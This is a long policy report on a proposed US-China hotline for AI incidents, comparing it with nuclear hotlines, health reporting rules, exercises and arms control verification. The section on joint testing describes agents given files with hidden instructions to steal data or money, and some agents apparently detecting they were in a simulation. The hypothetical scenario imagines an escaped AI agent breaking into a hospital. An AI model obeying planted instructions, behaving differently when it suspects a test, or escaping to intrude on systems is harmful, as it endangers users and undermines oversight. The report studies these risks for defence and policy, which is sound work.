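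Al-Sayed thinks the centres could be a template for AI, partly because a short message with fixed fields requires governments to settle technical and organisational questions in advance. An AI form might have fields for when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether it is ongoing, and whom to call. Neither government would have to reveal how the model works.

Al-Sayed's main objection is that governments know where their own missiles are, whereas AI companies hold the information about AI incidents. She calls copying the nuclear centres "pointless" unless the companies are regulated. That seems too strong, since an American contact who knew nothing about an incident could still pass a Chinese question to OpenAI and return the answer. But she is right that prompt warnings depend on what companies must report. She also worries that a channel between governments would distract from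 developers' responsibility for their own failures.

### When Washington called Beijing

The record of military contacts between the United States and China is less encouraging. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing there. American diplomats and officers struggled to get anyone in Beijing to take their calls, and the ambassador, Joseph Prueher, did not meet a senior Chinese diplomat until about twelve hours after the collision. The two presidents had had a direct telephone link since 1998, and the two armed forces had signed their maritime safety agreement the same year. Neither prevented an eleven-day standoff, which ended when Prueher delivered a letter of regret.

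The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese minister, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. A Chinese defence spokesman said on 9 February that the American action had not created a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Kurt Campbell, Joe Biden's senior adviser on Asia, had complained in 2021 that the few times Washington used a hotline to Beijing, it rang for hours in an empty room.

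The maritime talks have a similar weakness. China broke them off in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Since they resumed in April 2024, the two sides have met twice a year, according to UA.News, and their separate working group on crisis communication has met four times, according to Global Times. But these are scheduled meetings, and China cancelled the earlier ones during a crisis in which they might have been useful.

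### Two readings of an unanswered call

On a pessimistic reading, the lines to Beijing were useless. Governments set up crisis lines for the few hours when their forces might misread an accident, and in those hours nobody answered. It made little difference to the caller whether officials in Beijing were unwilling to speak, lacked permission or didn't know what had happened. All three may have been true in 2001, when Beijing depended on accounts from local commanders who had a strong incentive to blame the American crew.

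On the other reading, China refused Austin's call to show that it was angry and to deny Washington the appearance of a problem under control. Chinese strategists have often argued that crisis lines make American surveillance near China's coast less risky and so encourage more of it, and that offering them is like giving a seat belt to a driver who speeds. A government that thinks this way has a reason to be hard to reach. Diplomats kept talking in the meantime, and the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, telephoned China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, the day before the balloon came down and met him in Munich two weeks later.

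The second reading fits 2023 better, because China gave its reason in public. For 2001 the evidence is mixed. An outsider could distinguish the two readings more easily if the line carried routine calls, because an unanswered call could then be compared with the usual pattern. North and South Korean liaison officers used to call each other twice a day, so when North Korea stopped answering in April 2023 and did not resume, few people took it for a technical fault.

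More staff and better equipment can fix a crisis line that fails through neglect, but not one that a government has decided not to answer. Governments are most likely to stay silent deliberately after an incident that has angered the public, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

AI alerts may still do better than the calls of 2001 and 2023. Both times Washington wanted something from Beijing, first the return of its crew and then a conversation just after the United States had destroyed Chinese property. A warning about an escaped agent would give Beijing information it could use, and Chinese officers have taken calls of that sort. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 to say that the United States was not about to attack, and Li took both calls. Two calls are not many, but they suggest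 that the military record better predicts how Beijing would treat an American demand for an explanation than how it would treat an American warning.

### Contacts for cyber incidents

More than a hundred governments have joined a global directory of cyber contacts that the United Nations opened in May 2024. Participation is voluntary, and each government can list a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. Only participating governments have access to the directory, so outsiders can count its members but can't look up a particular country's contacts.

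The organisers planned to run communications checks every six months, using test messages to see whether each contact answers and how fast. A reply shows that somebody reads messages sent to that address, but not that the reader can interpret a technical report or has permission to disclose anything. A high response rate can also mislead if the contacts expect the test. Suppose 90 of 100 contacts reply within a day to a message announced a week earlier. An outsider still wouldn't know how many would reply within an hour on a public holiday. The ten that failed to reply are more informative, because the test was easy.

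In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, a group of government experts agreed that a state that acknowledges notice of a cyber incident is not accepting that the notice is accurate. The same rule would help an AI channel. A Chinese duty officer could then confirm receipt within minutes without conceding anything about who was responsible, and would have less reason to wait for instructions.

### Health focal points and the first days of COVID-19

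Public health has the most detailed arrangement for warning other countries. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that took effect in 2007, each of the 196 parties must have a national focal point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. Governments answer four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment. WHO may also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

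COVID-19 tested these rules from the start. On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission published a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases. In an early timeline, WHO wrote that the commission had "reported" the cluster, and many readers took this to mean that China had notified WHO. In June 2020 WHO published a fuller timeline, explaining that its own staff in China had found the notice on the commission's website. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, apparently later than the rules allow.

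American critics concluded that China had not properly notified WHO and had concealed the danger. The Chinese government answered that Wuhan had informed the public on 31 December and that it had briefed WHO regularly from 3 January. The dispute is partly about whether a notice on a city's website counts as a notification, and partly about when the 24-hour deadline began to run. The clock starts when a government makes its own assessment, and outsiders can't see when that happens. Whether China was candid once it had started to reply is a separate question. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, though none published it until 11 January.

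China had a focal point, and the trigger for reporting was far more precise than anything proposed for AI, but the warning came from a website. WHO's right to request information proved more useful than China's duty to report, because WHO could use it without waiting for Beijing to decide that the outbreak was serious. An AI channel between two governments would have no equivalent of WHO, but each government could have the same right to request information from the other.

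Reviewers of the health rules also found that many focal points lacked the authority or resources to do their job. They were often junior offices that needed approval before telling WHO anything. Governments had settled the names, the deadlines and the four questions at the start, but they did not require each country to designate a national authority to coordinate the work until they amended the rules in 2024, seventeen years later.

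### Can a symbolic channel grow into a working one?

Supporters of modest channels can point to several that grew. The 1963 line gained satellite circuits in the 1970s and fax machines in the 1980s. The risk reduction centres began with a few kinds of notification and later added others for new treaties and cyber incidents. At a panel reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that AI dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a step meant to reduce mistrust. On this view, the governments should open a simple line now and improve it as they learn, because negotiating a perfect one would take years.

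The opposing view is that a weak channel gives false comfort. Politicians can point to it when asked what they have done about AI, and put off the harder work of making companies report. A channel that both sides overrate could also make an accident more dangerous. Suppose Beijing believes the channel works and Washington would call about any accident. When an American AI agent breaks into the hospital and no call comes, because the company hasn't noticed, Chinese officials may infer that the break-in is an attack. Without a channel, they wouldn't have expected a call, so they would have inferred nothing from not getting one.

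The lines that grew had regular traffic from the start, whether hourly tests or treaty notifications. The presidential and military lines between Washington and Beijing had much less, and they performed worse. This suggests that regular traffic makes a line more reliable but doesn't prove it, since Washington and Moscow may have sent more messages because they took the danger more seriously. Still, regular traffic takes little effort, and it limits false comfort because each side learns what the other can actually do. There is reason for some optimism about a symbolic AI channel if the two governments start sending small messages on it, such as a monthly summary of incidents that companies have already made public. The sceptics have the better case if the governments plan to save it for a catastrophe.

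Triolo told VOA that a channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. If an American company reported flaws in its systems and those flaws were then used in a Chinese hacking campaign, the company and its allies in Congress would oppose any further reporting.

### The AI channel in December 2026

The idea of a US-China line for AI predates the September announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces it to Xi Jinping's meeting with Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023, when Xi appeared to want one. The Trump administration took little interest until spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. In May, a senior American official said that what form the channel would take and how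 formal it would be was "yet to be determined".

Seven months later, as of 3 December 2026, neither government had published a contact, a definition of the trigger or a response time.

| Question | What an earlier arrangement specified | Public answer for the AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends and receives messages? | One centre in each capital (risk reduction centres) | No office or official named |
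| What triggers a message? | Two yes answers out of four (health rules) | "Incidents", without a definition |
| How fast must the other side reply? | Within 24 hours of a request (health rules) | Nothing |
| Is somebody always on duty? | The link must work continuously (1963) | Nothing |
| Which language do they use? | Each side writes in its own (1963) | Nothing |
| Who must see the message? | The head of government, promptly (1963) | Nothing |

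Bessent and He Lifeng, the officials who lead the dialogue, are the closest thing to a pair of contacts. Mint describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. Their rank is a good sign, because they can reach their presidents and give orders to agencies. But neither can be available at all hours, and nothing published shows that they have delegated the task to an office that can. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its account matches the official texts.

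The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have helped with definitions. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI. When asked what these would involve, he said they "didn't get into definitions", according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which quotes him in translation. He was talking about safeguards in general, so officials may have separately discussed what would trigger use of the channel.

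The Chinese government's own list of outcomes includes the hotline, so Huxiu's commentator went too far in concluding in September that China had accepted the dialogue but not the hotline. The commentator based this on Chinese ministries avoiding confirmation of the hotline before the summit and on the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, calling it a concept. It is still unclear how much of the hotline China will accept in practice.

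The governments have said nothing about contacts for ten weeks, which is weak evidence of bad faith. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union also took ten weeks to go from a signed memorandum to a working line, but they had already agreed on the cables and equipment when they signed. The risk reduction centres took six and a half months to open, and the same interval for the AI channel would end in early April 2027. If the governments have named no offices by then, outsiders would have reason to begin suspecting that at least one of them wanted only the announcement.

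The governments may have exchanged names in confidence, and they have good reasons to keep personal phone numbers and the exact reporting threshold private. Those reasons don't apply to the name of an office or the date its staff last answered a test message.

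## What practice exercises show

Governments can use exercises to find out whether the official who answers a test message could also get a hospital's computers disconnected on a Saturday night. The United States and China have not announced any exercise of their AI channel, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear safety, arms control and public health, where governments have held exercises for decades.

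In a tabletop exercise, officials meet to talk through an invented incident. The exercise can be very small. *Biodefense* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, mentions one from 2013 with participants from two agencies and one state. A tabletop quickly reveals when an official doesn't know the procedure or when two delegations interpret the same event differently. It doesn't test whether the telephone lines work, because nobody makes a call.

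In a joint technical test, specialists from several governments run the same tests on the same systems and compare results. They learn whether their measurements agree and whether each of them can get access to the systems, but not what a minister would do with the results.

A live exercise uses the people, equipment and procedures of a real case, and it costs far more.

| Kind | Typical cost | Do people know the procedure? | Do both sides read the incident alike? | Do equipment and access work? |
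|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | A room and a day or two | Yes, in outline | Yes | No |
| Joint technical test | Months of specialists' time | Only for the specialists | Yes, on technical facts | Partly: models, software and data |
| Live exercise | Days or weeks, sometimes millions of dollars | Yes, under time pressure | Yes, if both sides play | Yes |

### Whether two sides read an incident alike

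An official told DefenseScoop (2024) about an unofficial US-China tabletop exercise on AI in which a weapon hits an aircraft and kills the other country's pilot. The players try to show that an algorithm made a mistake and nobody intended the death. The organisers could give the two countries fictional names, but the players quickly recognised that the real United States and China would not believe each other's claims of an accident.

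That is a lot to learn from a meeting, and it fits the theory of cheap talk. But the evidence is one official's recollection, and people who attend unofficial dialogues don't staff crisis lines. The advantage of these dialogues is that the same people can keep meeting. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University held 11 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and national security between October 2019 and January 2025, with consistent teams on both sides, according to Brookings (2025). A group like that could play the same scenario every year and see whether the answers change.

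The best record of joint technical tests on AI comes from the network of AI safety institutes that governments promised at Seoul. Its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States but not China.

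The network ran its first joint test in November 2024. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, a study of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the study, which was published in February 2025. The third test was the first to concentrate on agents, AI programs that plan and use tools by themselves. The network published the results of this test in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

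*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of that third test. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In Singapore's strand, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the model would read a file in which the testers had hidden an instruction to steal data or money.

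The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. An agent could fail without doing harm, by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to use its tools. The testers cared more about their methods than about the scores.

For an incident channel, the disagreements between judges are more interesting than the pass rates. Two AI models graded the agents' records alongside human annotators. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The humans also disagreed with each other about whether an agent does wrong if it sends personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and some declined to judge cases that others forced into a pass or a fail.

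The institutes were on friendly terms and had the same instructions, a complete record of what each agent had done, and time to discuss it. Chinese and American duty officers working at three in the morning with half the logs would surely disagree more often. A list of worked examples agreed in advance would help them more than a longer definition of "incident".

A government that takes part in a joint test may not be able to run one itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three joint tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third test and translated material into Kiswahili, but no document shows it running a model. Judging what a government can do therefore requires knowing what its staff did in the test, as well as that it joined.

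The network has since turned to writing guidance. Its members met in Seoul in 2026, completed their first best-practice document for outside evaluators, and plan more guidance on agents. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Singapore and South Korea also ran a smaller test of whether agents leak data during routine office work. But in November 2026, Adan and colleagues counted only three published tests by the network.

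The United States and China could copy the method without joining anything. If they tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download, neither would have to show the other a secret system.

### Rehearsing with real people and equipment

Nuclear accidents are the closest match to AI incidents because one country's mistake can hurt another before anyone has explained it. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Governments then adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rehearses every few years in the ConvEx-3 exercise.

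In the latest exercise, on 24 and 25 June 2025, more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations responded to a simulated severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2025). The exercise lasted 36 hours (World Nuclear News, *IAEA and Romania hosting nuclear emergency exercise*, 2025). Lithuania's nuclear inspectorate, VATESI, followed the accident as it developed, analysed it and prepared information for the other participants.

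An exercise on that scale can show whether dozens of national offices respond and can handle a stream of technical messages. It reveals little about how they would react to a surprise. The invitation, the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*, gave the dates, the plant and the kind of emergency, so every government could put its best people on shift.

When the exercise ended, IAEA official Carlos Torres Vidal said it had "demonstrated the strength of international cooperation" (Ednews, 2025). According to JOIFF's *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to Simulated Reactor Crisis* (2025), the agency would review the participants' feedback over the following weeks. Because he spoke before that review, his praise is evidence of little more than that the exercise took place.

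The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the ban on nuclear test explosions, rehearses inspections. From 3 November to 9 December 2014, it searched a desert area by the Dead Sea in Jordan that stood in for Maridia, a fictional country accused of a secret test (the Arms Control Association's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14) in Jordan* sets out the scenario). More than 200 experts took part, some of them playing Maridia's officials, and the exercise cost an estimated $10.3 million, according to Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (2014).

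Inspectors look for small aftershocks, which can lead them to the site of an underground explosion. They had tested their aftershock equipment and search plans in Austria and Hungary. At the exercise site near the Dead Sea, steep ground limited the system considerably, in ways that those tests had not led them to expect and that a tabletop exercise would not have revealed.

John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, gave the Jordan exercise a favourable first verdict, quoted in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014). His verdict is more useful than most because he could compare the exercise with a similar one the organisation held in Kazakhstan in 2008 and three smaller ones in the two years before Jordan, and he saw clear improvement on all of them. Skills fade between exercises, though, and Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored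 a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* lists the next in the series as IFE26, twelve years after Jordan. No real inspection has taken place, because governments can't request one until the treaty enters into force.

Rehearsals of warhead dismantlement are relevant to AI because in both cases a country has to let a rival check something without letting it learn how the thing works. In 2009 Britain and Norway held one of these rehearsals with their roles reversed. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the country dismantling a warhead, and Britain, which has them, played the inspector, so each had to meet the demands it would normally make of the other.

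France and Germany later organised a series of exercises called NuDiVe at the Jülich research centre in Germany. The first, in September 2019, tested a procedure for confirming that a warhead had been destroyed without letting inspectors see the weapon, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Nuclear Disarmament* (2019). The second, from 4 to 8 April 2022, involved seven inspectors, seven hosts from a fictitious nuclear power, and a decoy containing radioactive barium and californium instead of plutonium, according to the University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022).

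Those five days took organisers and participants thousands of working hours. According to the University of Hamburg, the organisers then published their methods and findings as fully as they could, so that other specialists could test the procedure and look for flaws. A separate team of evaluators had also written an extensive report on the first exercise, with suggested improvements, according to the Global Partnership, an international programme against weapons of mass destruction.

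In a smaller Swiss exercise in March 2023, inspectors visited a former air defence site near Menzingen to check that it held no nuclear weapons, under an imaginary agreement outlined in Open Nuclear Network's *Menzingen Verification Experiment*. One container was empty and another held depleted uranium. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that the instruments found nothing suspicious in the empty container and an anomaly in the other. Two containers are a very small sample, but the organisers could mark the result right or wrong, which they couldn't have done with a general impression that everyone had cooperated well.

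The hosts of all these arms control exercises wanted them to work. A government with something to hide would dispute the inspection area and make excuses to keep inspectors out, such as lost keys or a flooded road. The exercises show that a procedure can work, but not whether a particular government would let it.

### Does an exercise predict what happens in a crisis?

From 13 to 16 August 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic began, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, a new influenza started in China and spread around the world. According to HuffPost, officials in the scenario declared a pandemic on day 47, by which time they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

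HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the faults:

- Participants didn't know which agency was responsible for what, and HHS had no mechanism for directing other departments.
- HHS and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, kept their information in different computer systems, so they struggled to maintain a common picture of events.
- States were unsure which channel to use to ask for information or report it.
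- The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and HHS would need more than $10 billion in new money at once.

The head of the exercise signed his covering message on 9 December 2019, three weeks before Wuhan announced its first cluster of pneumonia cases. HHS later told GAO that it hadn't dealt with the findings because it was busy responding to COVID-19, and FEMA officials said the pandemic arrived before they could put solutions in place. Several of the faults found in the exercise then recurred, including shortages of protective equipment and poor coordination between health and emergency officials.

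GAO's audit comes close to a systematic comparison of exercises with later performance. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. It studied 19 reports, 11 on exercises and eight on real outbreaks, and found 155 weaknesses that affected several agencies. About two thirds of these concerned the tasks that an AI incident channel exists to perform, with 54 in coordinating operations and resources and 52 in managing information. GAO concluded that the same kinds of weakness had persisted for a decade and into the pandemic.

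This is weaker evidence that exercises predict real problems than it seems. The 19 reports contained more than 500 findings, so some were bound to match whatever went wrong in 2020. GAO's sample wasn't representative, and nobody can observe how the same agencies would have done without the exercises. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009, and gave the example of HHS and FEMA staff working side by side during COVID-19.

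The faults found in Crimson Contagion were a better guide to the real pandemic response than the successes. HHS recorded that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention successfully gave the public information and guidance during the exercise. GAO found that the White House and federal health officials gave inconsistent and conflicting messages during the real pandemic. The exercise could show that the communication channels worked, but not what politicians would say through them.

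The exercise also couldn't reveal faults in tasks that nobody practised. HHS had never rehearsed bringing Americans home during a pandemic. When the first flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, officials were unsure which agency was in charge.

An AI exercise would probably also be better at revealing technical failures than at predicting whether a government will take a call in a crisis. If the Chinese contact can't open an encrypted file in a rehearsal, he very likely can't open it in a crisis either. But the Chinese government may still refuse a real call, as it did in February 2023, even if its contact answers in four minutes in a rehearsal.

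### Secrets, shows and hard tests

Sceptics in both governments could object that an honest exercise gives too much away. An American team that takes nine hours to trace an escaped agent would show Beijing how long a hostile one could operate. *Disarmament inspections in virtual reality* (Hebel, Kuhr and colleagues, 2022) describes the same conflict in disarmament inspections, between the inspectors' need for openness and the host's security. NuDiVe reduced this conflict with a decoy, and AI specialists can do so with invented companies, invented logs and a model that is already public. But they can't disguise how quickly and how well their own staff react. Governments that find even this too sensitive could rehearse only the exchange of messages.

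Another suspicion is that governments hold exercises for publicity, and several signs would support it. If players know the script, they can prepare their answers. If junior officials stand in for ministers, the exercise shows how juniors think a minister would behave. If governments don't publish the findings, outsiders can't tell whether the exercise went well, and if governments don't repeat the exercise, outsiders can't tell whether anyone fixed the problems.

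Honest governments also withhold, lose or never write reports on their exercises. HHS told readers of the Crimson Contagion report to keep it in a locked container, and released it only in September 2020, four months after a freedom of information request. The National Academies note that American health agencies have no standard method for writing such reports and that worries about liability discourage candour. GAO could get detailed documents for only 42 of the 74 exercises in its review, partly because some agencies had never written a report or couldn't find one. A government's silence after an exercise is therefore only weak evidence that the exercise was a sham.

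An unannounced test is much harder to stage-manage than an announced one, because a government would have to keep its best team on duty all the time, and would then have a good contact office. Publishing a fault and its repair is embarrassing, unlike issuing a communiqué. But a cynical government could admit something trivial, such as an outdated telephone list, so the correction is convincing only if the fault could have ruined a real response.

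Some types of exercise are much stronger evidence than others, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an outsider thinks a government is 72 per cent likely to keep its promise to run an incident channel. If 50 per cent of governments that would keep the promise and 40 per cent of those that would break it would hold a scripted exercise, news of one raises the estimate only to 76 per cent. If 20 per cent of the governments that would keep the promise but only 2 per cent of the others would accept a surprise test and publish a serious fault, news of that raises the estimate to 96 per cent. Refusing the surprise test would be only weak evidence that a government will break its promise, since most governments that would keep it also refuse in this example.

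### A worked exercise for an AI incident

Suppose the United States and China agree to rehearse their channel once a year. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum on AI risks and incidents, and argue that the two countries have kept such forums going when meetings were regular and the scope was narrow. The exercise should also be narrow. The hypothetical design below tests only whether the two governments can recognise and contain an accidental break-in before either mistakes it for an attack.

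The scenario begins at 11 p.m. on a winter Saturday in Beijing (10 a.m. in Washington), when an American company's AI agent enters the records of a Chinese hospital. The same night, an ordinary criminal uses a stolen password to break into a second hospital. The players know about both break-ins but not which one the agent committed, so they could blame it for the wrong one or for both. A few hours later, they receive an ambiguous report that a third country may be interfering. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, used a similar complication in a simulated loss of control at an AI laboratory, which it describes in *Responding to the Unknown*.

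The organisers give the players prepared logs instead of releasing a live agent. This is safer, and it avoids a problem that Seah and colleagues had, where some agents showed signs of detecting that they were in a simulation. The next year the governments swap roles, and in the scenario a Chinese agent enters an American hospital.

Each side plays with whichever duty officers and interpreters are on shift. It also supplies an official who has the authority to order a hospital offline, an officer who can brief the armed forces, and security staff from an AI company and a hospital. Two referees from each government watch both teams. A timekeeper from a third country chooses the hour the exercise starts, within an agreed four-week window, and tells only the referees.

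Every message carries the word "exercise" in both languages so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to withdraw the warning.

**The clock.** All times run from the moment the first logs arrive.

| Time limit | What should have happened |
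|---|---|
| 1 hour | The company and the hospitals have each told their own government |
| 2 hours | One government has sent a warning, or asked "Is this yours?" |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | The other has acknowledged the message |
| 4 hours | An official with authority has isolated the affected systems, and both armed forces know that an accident is possible |
| 6 hours | Each side has separately recorded its judgement of both break-ins |
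| 2 days | The referees have agreed a list of faults |
| 6 months | Both sides have repaired the serious faults and taken another surprise test |

The first measure of success is how many limits the players met. The second is how far the two sides' judgements agree at six hours, when each answers the same ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI agent was involved, whether anybody intended harm, and whether the event met the trigger for using the channel. Two teams guessing at random would agree on eight or more answers about once in eighteen attempts, so eight is a reasonable target. Both sides could agree and still be wrong, so the referees also compare the answers with the facts.

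A third measure is whether either team recommended retaliation, such as a counter-attack on the other country's networks, before the facts were established. If either did, the whole exercise should count as a failure, no matter how quickly the teams exchanged messages.

The governments could safely publish the date, the offices that took part, the number of limits they met, the general type of each serious fault, and whether a repeat test confirmed the repair. They should withhold the logs, the phone numbers, the exact trigger and any weakness they haven't yet fixed. Precise response times could stay private too, since outsiders only need to know whether each limit was met.

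Results showing that the two sides met four of seven limits in the first exercise and six in the next would be better evidence of a working channel than a statement that they had held a successful exercise. The governments should also publish the four-week window for each exercise a year ahead. The window will sometimes fall during a dispute over chips or Taiwan, and outsiders would then see whether both sides still took part.

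## What arms control verification shows

The record of arms control inspections is a better guide than practice inspections to what verification can do between rivals. Practice inspections have hosts who want them to succeed, while arms control inspectors have sometimes had to work in countries whose governments wanted them to fail.

Verification starts with the wording of an agreement, which defines what would count as a breach. Officials then collect data, interpret it, judge whether the other side has complied, and decide how to respond if it hasn't. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) calls the judgement about compliance essentially political because the data nearly always leaves some doubt.

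Even good monitoring may not be enough to show a breach if a commitment is badly worded. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012. They never agreed on how to count a warhead, and they set no limit for any earlier date. Inspectors working under an older treaty still collected plenty of data, but neither government could have used it to show that the other was in breach. The September AI statements have a similar flaw because they don't define an incident.

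### From satellites to surprise visits

The least intrusive verification tools are photographic satellites, radar, and equipment that picks up electronic signals, all of which work from outside the other country. Governments would run them anyway to gather intelligence. Diplomats call them "national technical means", a phrase that first appeared in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that none of the Cold War treaties that used the phrase defined it.

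An agreement can make satellites more useful for verification. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. A 1979 treaty also required similar weapons under different limits, such as bombers with and without nuclear cruise missiles, to look different from the outside.

In a data exchange, each government hands over a list of its weapons and where it keeps them. A government that submits a false list takes a risk, because a single photograph of a missile in the wrong place can expose the lie. Governments keep the list up to date through notifications. Before a government moves or destroys a missile, it announces the plan, usually through the centres that handle such messages, and the other side can watch from above.

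Routine inspectors visit declared sites. Under the 1991 START treaty, they could pick a deployed missile at short notice and check that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared, which satellites cannot do. Some inspectors lived beside missile factories and monitored what left.

Challenge inspections are the most intrusive kind, because inspectors can go to places that the host never declared. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, but none ever has. A government that demands one may have to reveal how it became suspicious, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

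### Detecting a breach in time

No treaty can be verified perfectly, so governments need a standard for what is good enough. In the best-known standard, Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union for Ronald Reagan, said the United States should detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". James Baker, a later secretary of state, added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, quotes both and calls the combined standard the closest thing to an official American test.

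Nitze's standard covers how quickly a country can respond to a breach as well as how well it can detect one. A country that needs five years to build a counterweapon must detect a breach much earlier than one that needs five months.

Effective verification also depends on how much cheating would matter. Ford, writing when China had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, thought that secret material for another 30 would not upend the strategic balance. But material for one or two would matter enormously in a country that had none. A ban on all nuclear weapons would therefore be harder to verify effectively than a limit of several hundred, even with the same inspectors and satellites.

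Baker's addition is relevant to political commitments. If a government always reported its AI incidents two days late, each delay would do little damage, but the pattern would show how seriously it takes the promise.

### What random inspections can catch

Suppose a government declares 100 sites and breaks the rules at five of them. Inspectors choose sites at random, never visit one twice, and always find a breach where there is one. The chance that the first visit misses all five is 95 in 100. If it does, the chance that the second also misses is 94 in 99, then 93 in 98 for the third, and so on. Multiplying the first ten of these fractions gives 58 per cent, so ten inspections have a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one breach.

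| Random inspections | Breaches at 5 of 100 declared sites | Breach at 1 of 100 declared sites | Breaches only at undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% | 0% |
| 30 | 84% | 30% | 0% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Inspectors can make large-scale cheating risky without visiting most of the sites. If the five breaches continue and inspectors draw a new random sample of ten sites each year, the chance of catching at least one breach reaches 80 per cent after three years. But detection depends heavily on the quality of inspections. If inspectors notice only half of the breaches at the sites they visit, ten visits have a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one, instead of 42 per cent.

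The last column shows the main weakness. A government can list 100 sites, move the forbidden work to an unlisted 101st, and pass every inspection. The inspectors' report would be accurate but would not reveal the breach.

Treaties partly address the problem of hidden weapons by requiring all restricted weapons to stay at declared sites. Any missile found elsewhere is then a breach, so analysts can prove cheating without counting the rest, though they still have to find that missile. If satellites, defectors and intercepted messages together have a 20 per cent chance each year of revealing a secret site, the chance over five years is 67 per cent. Inspecting declared sites also helps, because it forces a cheating government to build separate factories, stores and transport, which cost money and leave traces.

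### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Within three years of the treaty taking effect in June 1988, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviet Union could keep the same number at an American plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and ten a year by the end of the inspection period.

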